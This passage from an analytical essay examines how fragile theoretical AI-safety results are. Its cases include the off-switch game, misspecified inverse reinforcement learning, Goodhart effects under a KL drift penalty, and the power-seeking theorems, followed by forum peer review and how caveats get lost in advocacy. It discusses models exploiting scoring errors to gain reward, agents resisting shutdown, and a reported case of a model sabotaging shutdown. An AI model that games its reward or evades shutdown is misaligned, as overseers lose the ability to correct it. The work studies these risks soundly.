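This is the familiar sensitivity to human error, described differently. Neth adds an explanation of why the argument fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. But a robot that defers has to obey the answer it gets. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, asking would never lower the expected value, although at ε = 2 per cent Rob would make the booking regardless of her reply.

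Designers were supposed to make robots uncertain about human preferences because nobody can write those preferences down correctly. Neth also argues that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

### Other models, other testers

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring someone's preferences from their behaviour. It requires a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and the three most common models date from 2000, 2007 and 2010. One assumes that people act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, as in the off-switch paper. The third is a related model of noisy choice. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how people can depart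 from each model without changing which actions the inferred preferences recommend. They found that no departure from the optimality model is safe in this sense, while any departure from the Boltzmann model is safe if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value to a person as it is delayed. Suppose a cake is worth 10 to someone and a tart 15, but she values anything that arrives tomorrow at half its worth. Offered the cake today or the tart tomorrow, she takes the cake, since 10 is more than 7.5. An observer who thinks she values tomorrow's rewards at nine tenths of today's will conclude that the tart is worth at most 11.1 to her. If he then has to choose between giving her the tart and a biscuit worth 12, he will give her the biscuit, though she would prefer the tart.

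Skalse and Abate had applied a strict standard, requiring the inferred preferences to recommend *exactly* the right actions. They wrote that a slightly wrong discount rate would presumably still give a result similar to the truth, and left that case for future work. Fifteen months later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors, including those from wrong discount rates. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier guess.

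Developers train a language model to earn a high score from a second model that predicts human ratings, and they add a penalty for drifting away from the language model's original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the assumption that this penalty, called KL divergence, limits the damage when the predicted ratings are wrong. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that true performance starts to fall if the model drifts too far, which supports using the penalty.

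Whether the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors in the score are. Suppose training adds 10 to the model's average score through outputs overrated by at least t, which the model must then produce with probability 10/t. If it originally produced such outputs with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail), the penalty is about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. The model can therefore gain the same 10 points with a smaller penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors. If the original probability was e^(−t) (a light tail), the penalty is about 10 in both cases.

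Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can score as high as one likes with almost no drift from the original model, while being no more useful than before training. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, they prove that relaxing the penalty on drift lets quality grow without limit. They then tested two openly available scoring models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also disclose the fragility of their positive result in the original paper, reporting that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice and that replacements that seem sufficient often aren't.

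Turner's sequel made a result less fragile. The 2021 theorems assumed an agent that acts optimally and sees the whole state of its world. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers redirects the rule from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. The rule isn't optimal or even sensible. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable and has no tendency toward B.

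When the example is applied to agents, the number stands for an agent's goal, A for dying immediately, and B for the larger set of outcomes open to a survivor. Agents whose choices can be redirected this way will mostly survive, whether they choose optimally, at random or by learning from experience. The matching chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), motivates the work by noting that the real world is not fully observable and that agents won't be perfectly optimal. These points had appeared as cautions in a conclusion in 2021, and a year later they were the reason for a new paper. But the tendency is still defined by counting settings equally, so the earlier doubt about which goals designers actually choose remains.

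### How long it took, and who did it

The delays below are measured from the original work's first preprint, if there was one. A conference or journal is listed only if the paper itself names it.

| Original result | Assumption tested | Tested by | Date and delay | Where | Original authors involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game (November 2016) | The robot has the right model of the human | Milli and colleagues | May 2017, 6 months | Preprint | Three of four |
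| Off-switch game | Human errors and robot beliefs follow particular formulas | Wängberg and colleagues | August 2017, 9 months | Preprint | No |
| Off-switch game | The robot's code represents rewards correctly | Carey | September 2017, 10 months | Preprint | No |
| Off-switch game | One round, rational human, free answers | Freedman and Gleave | 2022, 5 to 6 years | Alignment Forum | No |
| Off-switch game | The human knows what the robot knows | *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | November 2024, 8 years | Preprint | One of four |
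| Off-switch game | The robot reasons ideally and reads preferences correctly | Neth | February 2025, 8 years | *Philosophical Studies* | No |
| Models of human choice (2000 to 2010) | The model is exactly right | Skalse and Abate | December 2022, 12 to 22 years | AAAI conference | No |
| Models of human choice | The model is nearly right | Skalse and Abate | March 2024, 14 to 24 years | Preprint | No |
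| Drift penalty in training on human ratings (Gao and colleagues, October 2022) | Extreme scoring errors are very rare | Kwa and colleagues | July 2024, 21 months | Preprint | No |
| Power-seeking theorems (December 2019) | The agent acts optimally | Turner and Tadepalli | June 2022, 2½ years | Preprint | Yes |

The table includes only results that have a follow-up, so it doesn't give a rate. Six of the ten rows concern one famous game, which probably attracted far more scrutiny than most results do. The table does show that fragility findings get published, that outsiders produce many of them, and that they can take anywhere from six months to decades to appear.

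In each case the researchers turned sensitivity into a result that could stand alone. Carey and Neth built counterexamples, Skalse and Abate proved necessary and sufficient conditions, and Turner and Tadepalli found a more general theorem. Discussing fragility in an original paper takes space from the main claim and weakens it, but in a follow-up fragility is the main claim, and a worse failure makes the paper more striking.

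A funder or a rival research programme may also welcome a finding of fragility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Carey's work. Carey judged the robot by a standard of corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 while pursuing a different approach to the off switch.

This probably filters what readers learn. A modest finding, such as a theorem that holds until the human errs 40 per cent of the time, is useful to anyone who wants to use the result but is usually too small for a paper of its own. Some follow-ups do mostly confirm the original. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) rebuilt the game in another formalism and again found that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But the natural place for a small qualification is a sentence in the original paper, and a later paper is unlikely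 to supply it.

### Explanations that need no bad incentive

An author might have a good reason to leave the testing to others. Most new models attract little interest, so a full robustness analysis of each would waste effort that the field could spend on the few that matter. People can test a simple model once they want to use it, and they may be better at testing it than its author. Neth, for example, drew on work about decision makers who rationally avoid information, which few roboticists would have known.

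*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar split. Some researchers build more accurate models of human behaviour, while others work out how inaccurate a model can be before inferences based on it become unreliable. The second group's results show how accurate the first group's models need to be.

Analysing a model's fragility can also be too hard when the model is published. Showing that a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong preferences requires a measure of distance between preferences. The numerical difference between rewards doesn't work, because rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are close but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate used a measure that avoids this problem, but it dates from 2023 and so was not available for the models from 2000 to 2010. Weakening an assumption may even leave nothing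 to prove. Neth describes this as a dilemma, because strong assumptions give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real agents, while weak ones cover more agents but guarantee little.

Difficulty doesn't explain every row. The file-deletion example takes four numbers, and Neth's threshold takes one line of algebra. The better excuse in these cases is that authors can't tell in advance which assumption matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed uncertainty in the human's information about the robot's plans among the complications for future work, alongside a second human and a cost for disabling the switch. They had no obvious reason to single out the first of these, and it would have been hard to guess that a better-informed human may get *less* deference. Skalse and Abate's remark about discount rates suggests that even specialists in sensitivity guess wrong.

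A last defence is that critics misunderstand what such a model is for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare theirs to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which nobody rejects for leaving out details of real prisoners' situations. On this view, the off-switch game isolates one mechanism, that uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to consult them. Human error works against that mechanism but doesn't remove it, just as friction doesn't refute the law of inertia. Commenting on the forum post, a writer who is evidently Gleave says that, to the best of his knowledge, the original authors never believed they had solved corrigibility under Carey's conditions.

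This argument defends the theorem well, but the rest of the paper less well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write that they believe the core insights generalize beyond the simplification, and they recommend a way to design machines. A model that only isolates a mechanism can't support a design recommendation until someone shows that the mechanism outweighs whatever opposes it.

### Telling these explanations apart from incentives

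If authors omit fragility checks because the checks are difficult, original papers should include those that take an afternoon and lack those that need new mathematics. The off-switch paper fits this fairly well, since it analyzes the kind of human error that is easiest to handle. Other explanations differ in which findings they predict will be missing. Among checks that take equal effort, authors who leave testing to others, or who can't tell which assumption matters, should omit reassuring and damaging results about equally often, while authors who fear for their standing, or who want a result to persuade, should omit the damaging ones more often.

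Page limits would not create that imbalance. They would lead authors to cut analyses from the short version of a paper and restore them in a longer one. The finished papers in the table can't show which results authors already had when they published, though dated drafts, notebooks and submission records could.

We can more easily observe what the original authors write after a follow-up has appeared. By then the analysis exists and they know about it, so neither difficulty nor ignorance can excuse an unqualified claim. The little evidence here suggests that they do qualify their claims. Milli and colleagues describe the earlier result as a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Stuart Russell co-wrote, as he did the 2016 paper, restricts the original theorem to a fully informed, rational human and lists who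 has relaxed which assumption. But both papers needed those conditions to explain why their own work was new. A harder test would be how the same authors describe the theorem when they cite it to support something else.

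## Publishing on forums without referees

Freedman and Gleave's test of the off-switch game and Turner's later assessment of his power-seeking theorems are two of the frankest admissions of fragility so far, and both appeared on forums. Forum authors can write such admissions at any length and add them years later, but they can also leave them out.

### What happens to a post

LessWrong is a general discussion site whose users write a great deal about AI. Its team launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018 for more specialized work. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented it as a hub for technical research and discussion.

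According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), posts by the forum's 50 to 100 members go up immediately. Anyone else's post goes up immediately on LessWrong and enters a queue for the forum. The researcher hears within three days whether it was accepted, and a rejection comes with at least one sentence of explanation. Administrators can consider LessWrong users' reactions, and interest from several members counts in the post's favour. Any member can also promote a LessWrong post to the forum. As a rule of thumb, anything worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome. An administrator could reject a theorem about an idealized model because the researcher hadn't examined the theorem's assumptions, but these rules don't require anyone to check whether she had.

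Readers then vote and comment. Votes add up to a score called karma, which the two sites keep separately. The score doesn't show why people voted, so a reader who found a gap in the proof may lower the score as much as one who found the proof dull. A commenter can ask for a missing condition, as Givoli asked Turner, but nobody has to comment and the author doesn't have to answer. Authors can edit their posts at any time, and nobody can make them add a correction.

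Early users did want this kind of material. During the forum's trial period, the team asked 34 of them how often they wanted to see various types of post, on a scale where 4 meant every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw. New theoretical research scored 4.4, the highest of the types reported. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1.

The last step is the yearly LessWrong Review, in which users review posts that are one to two years old. Under the rules for posts from 2024, announced in *Are we full of bullshit?*, a post needs two positive votes to enter a month of discussion and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Voters judge how important the post's contribution was. Optional prompts for reviewers have included whether the post makes accurate claims and how the reviewer knows, which is the closest any step comes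 to a question about robustness.

### Why the founders preferred a forum to a journal

The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they thought it could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" and help researchers with very different approaches develop common standards. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, quotes their statement in its entry on the Alignment Forum.

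A rough calculation shows how forum readers could catch errors as reliably as referees. Suppose, for illustration, that a referee who has to read a proof notices a missing condition with probability 0.4, and a casual forum reader does so with probability 0.02. The probability that at least one of three referees notices it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. With 200 forum readers the probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, but with ten readers it is only 18 per cent. The forum needs about 76 readers to match the three referees.

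The calculation assumes that readers notice problems independently of one another. People who learned the subject from the same posts probably share blind spots, which makes a large readership less of an advantage. A reader who notices a problem also has to take the trouble to write it down.

In 2021 a forum user proposed a journal of AI alignment. Some theoretical work was hard to publish at machine learning conferences. One example was *Logical Induction*, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Posts on the forum rarely got feedback as thorough as a referee's report. Knowledgeable researchers did criticize each other's drafts, but in private documents that other readers couldn't see. If a colleague finds a fragile assumption in such a document, outsiders can't tell whether the author fixed the problem or dropped the subject.

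The proposed journal would have published signed reviews beside each paper. Authors would have had to explain how their research helped to align AI and, in a separate document, describe any dangers of publishing it. The proposal did not require them to report how sensitive their results were to their assumptions, although referees could have asked for this.

Several commenters doubted that referees would help. One, who had published a few physics papers, said the only useful thing a referee had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo, though they later warmed to peer review "if done right". Another saw peer review mainly as quality control and thought the most valuable feedback suggested how to combine ideas, which was more likely to happen in private documents or comment sections. But this commenter also admitted to going months without reading the forum, and then having little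 motivation to comment on a two-month-old post. That is a problem for the founders' argument, since a journal editor can at least send a paper to a particular person and ask for a reply.

Others objected to the timing. One commenter argued that a journal exists largely to certify quality, and that a new one would have too little prestige to do that. Alignment papers were getting into established conferences more easily, even if authors felt pressure to make their research more conventional. The commenter suggested reconsidering in one and a half to three years. It took longer than that, but a philanthropically funded Alignment Journal is now in preparation.

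### Three reviewers try it out

In the same year, Shimi, Collman and Perret began reviewing posts in depth in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to find out what peer review for the field might look like. They summarized each post, identified its hypotheses and considered its relevance to alignment. The trial had no comparison group to show what ordinary comments would have caught.

One of the posts was *Learning Normativity*, a theoretical research agenda by Abram Demski. Demski wanted a machine to learn correct behaviour even though it can't fully trust any feedback, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. His main example was language, which people learn without seeing a complete set of rules.

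Perret, who wrote up the review, objected that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. Journalists and novelists follow different norms that often conflict. The reviewers also examined Demski's suggestions for stopping the regress of feedback about feedback. Combining all the levels in one learner would work only if the levels together contained a finite amount of useful information. Letting one level accept feedback about itself would make the outcome depend heavily on the system's initial beliefs, and different systems might never converge.

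The second of these comes close to a fragility statement, since the reviewers named an assumption and said that the outcome is sensitive to it. They didn't work out how sensitive. They also didn't hold the problem against Demski, because an agenda is supposed to describe open problems. The post contained no finished theorem, so we can't tell from this case how they would have treated one.

They also reviewed a forecasting post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. They found that an important step, about which tasks larger language models would master, relied on an argument Kokotajlo had linked to but not spelled out. They wrote that the post's relevance depended mostly on whether anyone could obtain that much computing power soon. Kokotajlo replied that it didn't. He had described the increase as magic and used it only to identify what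 people disagreed about.

Kokotajlo was still dismayed by the review almost two years later, when he commented on *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023). Raemon, the LessWrong organizer who had written that post, agreed that the reviewers had misdescribed this part of Kokotajlo's argument but valued their work on the details. The three reviewers were careful and found one hidden assumption, but they also attributed to Kokotajlo an assumption he hadn't made, so an unqualified report that a result is fragile can be wrong too.

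The trial also showed that public review can put authors' reputations at risk, which anonymous refereeing mostly avoids. One commenter warned that even highly accomplished authors already hesitated to post for fear of damaging their reputations, and that an author's friends would read a public review. The commenter wanted reviewers to ask permission first. The reviewers agreed to at least notify authors, and said they had chosen their first two subjects by asking people what they wanted reviewed. Authors who volunteer for review are probably less worried than most about what reviewers will find.

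### What the yearly review delivers

By January 2023, many people in the field had told Habryka that they wanted more review. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, Habryka (2023) encouraged them to use the yearly review for this, since users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was sceptical because he expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. He usually found discussion of the details useful, but in his experience commenters on the two sites were not very good at it. Another user answered that reviewers needn't be better thinkers than the authors as long as they made different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect them to catch much. He did write technical feedback, mostly on papers and in private. He estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work,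 because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

Raemon tried paying people to write reviews. By the time of *Highlights and Prizes*, he had awarded $4,425, typically $50 to $100 for a review that took some effort and at most $200. He reported that nobody had yet written a particularly in-depth review during that review phase, and offered $300 to $1,000 for very comprehensive ones. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists the next year's prizes, which totaled $2,900 for 31 reviews.

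According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them for review. Of these, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 earned a place in the site's permanent "Best of" collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reported 100 reviewers for 6,264 posts. These totals cover all subjects, from parenting to quantum mechanics, and don't show how many reviewers examined a proof.

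Some reviewers of theoretical work do ask about its assumptions. In the 2021 round, a user called Akash reviewed *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. The report includes fragility findings as part of its method, which is to propose a training strategy, describe a case in which it would fail, and then try another. But Akash had met many readers who couldn't tell what the whole project took for granted, such as whether it presupposed a superintelligent predictor that had somehow not already overpowered humanity. He also wanted a better argument for rejecting a strategy because of a single counterexample instead of estimating how much the strategy improved the odds.

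In a more recent case, Turner dismissed a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that tamper with their own reward, because reinforcement learning, Turner argued, doesn't produce systems that try to maximize reward. A reviewer answered that Bostrom meant systems that keep learning while they act and that pursue long-term consequences. This argument is about the conditions under which a claim holds, and it concerns the same doubt that led Turner to disown his earlier theorems. Another reviewer, looking back at their own theorems about learning, explained that the linear setting was convenient because people know how to prove things in it, and mentioned that one version still lacked an efficient algorithm.

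A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so the first critic to review a weak post helps it qualify. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* noted that a critic could instead wait until somebody praised the post, and suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards qualification. Another thought the review process was badly designed for finding errors, because it is meant to identify good posts rather than refute popular ones. Someone replied that anyone can compare the ordinary votes with the review votes to see which popular posts did poorly in the review.

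That comparison would show which posts lost support, but not whether a lack of rigour was the reason. No study seems to have tested whether more rigorous posts get more votes on either site, or whether critical posts score lower than others. Votes from people with more karma also count for more in the yearly review, so people whose writing readers already like have more say over which posts count as the best. The organizers have at least tried to honour dissent. When they announced the 2024 results, they thanked the reviewer voters disagreed with most, and said that at least one of his reviews had influenced how the announcement's author voted.

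### Room for caveats, and readers who miss them

Turner blamed limited space for leaving a rule out of his conference paper. A forum author can't use that excuse, since a post has room for every calculation that a conference paper would move to an appendix. Forum authors also have a customary place to state doubts, since many posts begin with an *epistemic status*, a line or paragraph saying how confident the author is and how much work went into the post.

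An epistemic status needn't include a robustness statement. An author presenting the off-switch theorem might write, "Confident in the proof, less sure that it matters in practice." This is honest and more than many papers offer, but readers still don't know how large the human's errors can be before the result fails. The author can write the note without having calculated anything. The note may even make a weak result easier to disclose, because readers tend to forgive a mistake in a post that its author has labelled as tentative.

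Authors can also correct a post long after publication. Turner put his warning where anyone who opens the page will see it. Flaws that other people find usually appear further down, in the comments. A reader of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* alone would have missed the later discussion of it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered some questions about the report in comments after its release, and Nate Soares took up others in posts seven and nine months later.

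*The 2023 LessWrong Review* acknowledges the same problem with reviews, which it says "kinda disappear-into-the-void". Someone who follows a link to a post years later won't necessarily see an extensive critique of it. The LessWrong team therefore began to show reviews with at least 10 karma wherever the site features a winning post. In *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*, an organizer hoped that authors would also fix notable errors, but conceded that they might not agree something is an error. Only the 50 winners get this treatment, about 1 per cent of the posts written in 2024. People who learn a post's conclusion from a talk or another paper, without visiting the site, won't see the reviews or corrections.

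Forums could still help show how much page limits matter. Authors who cut robustness statements only for lack of space should restore them when they write up the same theorem for a forum. Authors who left them out to protect their reputations have no reason to restore them, because a forum post is at least as public as a paper. Comparing the paper and forum versions of a few dozen results would be a modest project, but nobody appears to have done it.

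## Theoretical results in public argument about AI risk

Most people who hear of a theorem about AI risk never open the paper or forum post. They read a sentence or two in someone else's report, and the writer of that report chose which conditions to repeat. If advocacy discourages robustness statements, public argument is a likely place to see it, because people use the result there to persuade. But when a condition is missing, the original authors may have withheld it or someone may have dropped it in the retelling, and only the former would help explain why papers lack robustness statements.

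### Which conditions survive a retelling

The power-seeking theorems are a convenient test because the paper's abstract states several conditions in a few lines. Turner and colleagues write that "certain environmental symmetries" are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power, and they limit their claim about most reward functions to environments with those symmetries.

A year later, Turner and Tadepalli summarized the result in the sequel's abstract by saying that most reward functions in fully observable environments have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping options open and staying alive. The summary includes full observability and optimality, the two conditions the sequel relaxes, but omits the symmetry condition. Without that condition the claim is false, because the one-way street is fully observable and yet most reward functions favour giving up an option at its first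 state.

Turner already knew about the street, so ignorance can't explain the omission. Lack of space might explain it, since an abstract is short and the cited paper gives the full condition. A wish to hide weaknesses is an unlikely explanation, because the next sentence warns that real agents may not meet the two remaining conditions.

Other people's summaries vary more. *Power-Seeking AI*, a web report by EA Crux Project, opens its research summary by describing a move from "speculative concern to demonstrated phenomenon requiring immediate intervention". It mentions Markov decision processes, optimal policies and most reward functions, but not symmetry, and it says that policies "systematically" seek power where the original paper says they "tend to". It also defines power as the ability to reach diverse future states, whereas Turner and colleagues' POWER is an average over many goals.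 An appendix to their paper explains why a related measure, which in simple worlds just counts reachable states, gives odd answers.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that treats human override as a cost to an AI system, quotes the symmetry condition from the abstract and concludes that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences" because researchers have proved or measured it wherever they currently can. One of the settings it lists is "optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions", which moves the symmetry from the environment to the rewards. This is a reasonable gloss on "most", since counting every permutation equally amounts to a symmetric distribution. But symmetric rewards are not sufficient on their own, since the car on the one-way street still tended to drive on when its rewards were symmetric.

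The same passage ends with two caveats: it is an open question whether trained systems represent shutdown as a cost, and Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. So at least one later paper includes his correction, though its headline is much bolder.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, restated the theorems to criticize them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he gives the symmetry condition, defines "most" and adds a requirement that no other action lead to the same states.

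| Passage | Symmetry in the environment | Optimal policies | What "most" counts | Warning about real systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, abstract | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Turner and Tadepalli, abstract | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| EA Crux Project, start of research summary | No | Yes | No | No |
| *The Veto Variable*, passage on formal results | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Thorstad, account of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

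Five passages are too few to show how often conditions get dropped, and it is unclear how many people have read the less formal ones. Still, every passage keeps the word "optimal", which is easy to repeat. The meaning of "most" takes a paragraph to explain, and only the critic explains it fully. Writers may well be more likely to drop a condition the longer it takes to state, whatever their purpose.

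An advocate may not need the theorem. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, has ranked AI risk as the most pressing of these problems since 2016. The main text of its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues, without mentioning a theorem, that AIs may seek power. It reasons that a system with long-term goals would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, just as someone who wants to drive to another city must first get fuel. The rest of the support comes from experiments, such as Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down.

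The informal argument has no symmetry condition, but it is hedged in some places and not in others. 80,000 Hours first says that advanced systems *may* seek power if nobody takes specific countermeasures. Some paragraphs later, it says the best way for an AI to pursue its goals "would be to pre-emptively disempower humanity". In the next paragraph, it allows that the AI might negotiate and share resources instead. A reader who quotes only the second statement, without the qualifications before and after it, will overstate the case.

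### Misreadings that serve no cause

Critics of AI safety also misunderstand the theorems. In the forum exchange about the one-way street, Givoli mentioned that perhaps the most influential critic of AI safety within effective altruism seemed to think an earlier version of the paper had formalized the instrumental convergence thesis, the old argument that power helps with almost any goal. A wish to make AI sound dangerous can't explain that critic's misunderstanding. Turner replied that he had since talked with the critic about the newer results and their limitations.

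Thorstad's careful account contains a smaller slip. He says that agents tend to avoid 1-cycles, which he describes as "states which can only transition into themselves". In the original paper, a 1-cycle is any state where the agent *can* stay if it chooses, and many of the best long-run outcomes are 1-cycles. Turner and colleagues explicitly warn that their corollary is about where agents stay and doesn't say that they avoid entering such states. For example, a robot may well idle for a while in the middle of a room.

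Thorstad's slip makes the theorem sound broader than it is, which doesn't help his case against it, and his objections don't depend on the slip. Even a philosopher who worked through the definitions looking for faults lost a distinction that was spelled out in the paper, so a missing condition in an advocate's summary is poor evidence that advocacy caused the omission.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

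Even if papers listed every condition on their theorems, the theorems would not be enough to support the public argument. That argument depends on a claim that Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. On this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that power is useful for most goals. Thorstad writes that money is useful for many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

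He raises five challenges to theorems that people offer in support of this claim.

| Challenge | What the theorems provide | What the public claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Premise shifting | Agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown | Agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity |
| Wise fool problem | A simple model of an agent that learns from or maximizes reward | A reason why an agent clever enough to defeat humanity would still think so simply |
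| Designer neutrality | A result that assumes almost nothing about who designs the agent | A reason why real designers would end up with dangerous goals |
| Threat durability | A danger within the model | A danger that no easy technical change removes |
| Amorality | Agents without moral understanding or motivation | A reason why agents that understand morality would ignore it |

Turner and colleagues conjecture that, for agents that care enough about the future, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This invites the charge of premise shifting. But two paragraphs later, in their discussion section, they admit that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Thorstad made the same objection three years later. Anyone who repeats the conjecture without the admission leaves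 out a caveat published in the same paper.

Thorstad's example for threat durability works like a robustness analysis. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Inside, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in one of three other states, with independent random rewards drawn in the same way. Shutdown is best with probability 1/4. If Dreamland's nine states replace shutdown, the best of the twelve states lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4. With 297 Dreamland states, the probability rises to 99 per cent. The same reasoning that implied agents tend to avoid shutdown now implies that they tend to enter Dreamland.

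If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remedy. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to shutdown as well. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. A defender of the theorems might too, and could say that the outside world offers outcomes that differ in ways that matter for most goals, while shutdown is one outcome however finely someone describes it. But that defence, like Turner's reply about Givoli's enlarged states, relies on a judgement about goals that the theorems don't supply.

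Designer neutrality is easiest to see in an older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), which Thorstad also examines. Their Bit Universe has regions filled with bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 anywhere and can use it to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. Each region has a weight, which is the value the agent places on each 1 there. If the weight is 1 in the region where humans live and 3 in another, the agent gains 2 in value from each transfer out of the human region. If the weights are swapped, the agent strips the other region to benefit the human one. The theorem is the same in both cases, and the weights the modeller chooses determine which region the agent strips.

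Thorstad thinks designers would naturally make the human weight large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a large weight isn't enough. They argue that an agent that fills the human region with 1s pushes it to an extreme, and that what people want is too complicated for that to satisfy them. Thorstad calls this point important but points out that their theorems don't support it.

A later version, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), raises three challenges to Turner's theorem and sharpens the complaint about permutations. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rob her. Listing more crimes the first man could commit adds more swapped versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Thorstad concludes that we learn little about an agent from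 counting permutations until someone explains how its training could have produced the permuted values.

His own evidence that AI systems understand morality is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave moral reasons. A refusal in conversation doesn't show what a system would do when it can act, and the shutdown experiments that 80,000 Hours cites are evidence against his view. Reassuring arguments about AI risk can also depend on an assumption that nobody has tested by varying it.

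Some sympathetic readers of the theorems also state their limits. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls the theorems valuable but objects that they make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's final goals, in particular that the agent maximizes, or has learned to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards received at separate times. The paper still finds something "importantly right" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, and it formalizes that idea in a more general framework. It argues that such results are more likely to predict what artificial agents do if those agents will have chances to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

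### What Turner wanted readers to take away

When Turner shared the sequel online, he called the usual worries about "utility maximization" subtly misguided, then recalled that whenever he had imagined posting the paper, he felt that "sharing this result will just make it worse." He presumably feared that a correct theorem would lend support to a mistaken picture of AI systems. He also thought the sequel was better than the original for communicating concerns about power-seeking to machine learning researchers, because only the sequel had some chance of applying to realistic agents.

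In a footnote, he said he was still proud of the first paper and considered its "more doomy tone" about the risk from advanced AI a strength. He later added a footnote to that remark, saying that as of September 2024 he was no longer as pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI.

The remark about tone is direct evidence that an alignment theorist valued a paper partly for how alarming it sounded, but it doesn't show that he withheld a condition to make it sound that way. In the same post he wrote that the first paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target "super strongly", and mentioned the disclaimers he had since added. This would be strange if he were trying to protect an alarming message. He may also have liked the tone because he believed it was accurate at the time. An author who believed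 that wouldn't feel that he was hiding anything, but he might still put the frightening implication in the main text and the counterexample in an appendix. Nothing he has written confirms or rules out that this happened.

### Proofs that promise safety

A theorem can also attract people because it reassures them. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building advanced AI that provably meets requirements set by humans. They argued that AI tools would soon make this technically feasible, and that it is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Part of the appeal is that no adversary, however intelligent, can make a valid proof wrong.

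A proven guarantee can fail without an adversary if the proof is about a model that differs from the machine. Suppose a program brakes a car 45 metres before any obstacle. At 20 metres per second, a car that slows by 5 metres per second every second stops in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the program provably prevents collisions. If wet tyres reduce the braking rate to 4, the car needs 50 metres and crashes, although the proof is still valid for the model. A robustness statement would add that the guarantee holds only while the braking rate stays above about 4.4, 11 per cent below the assumed value.

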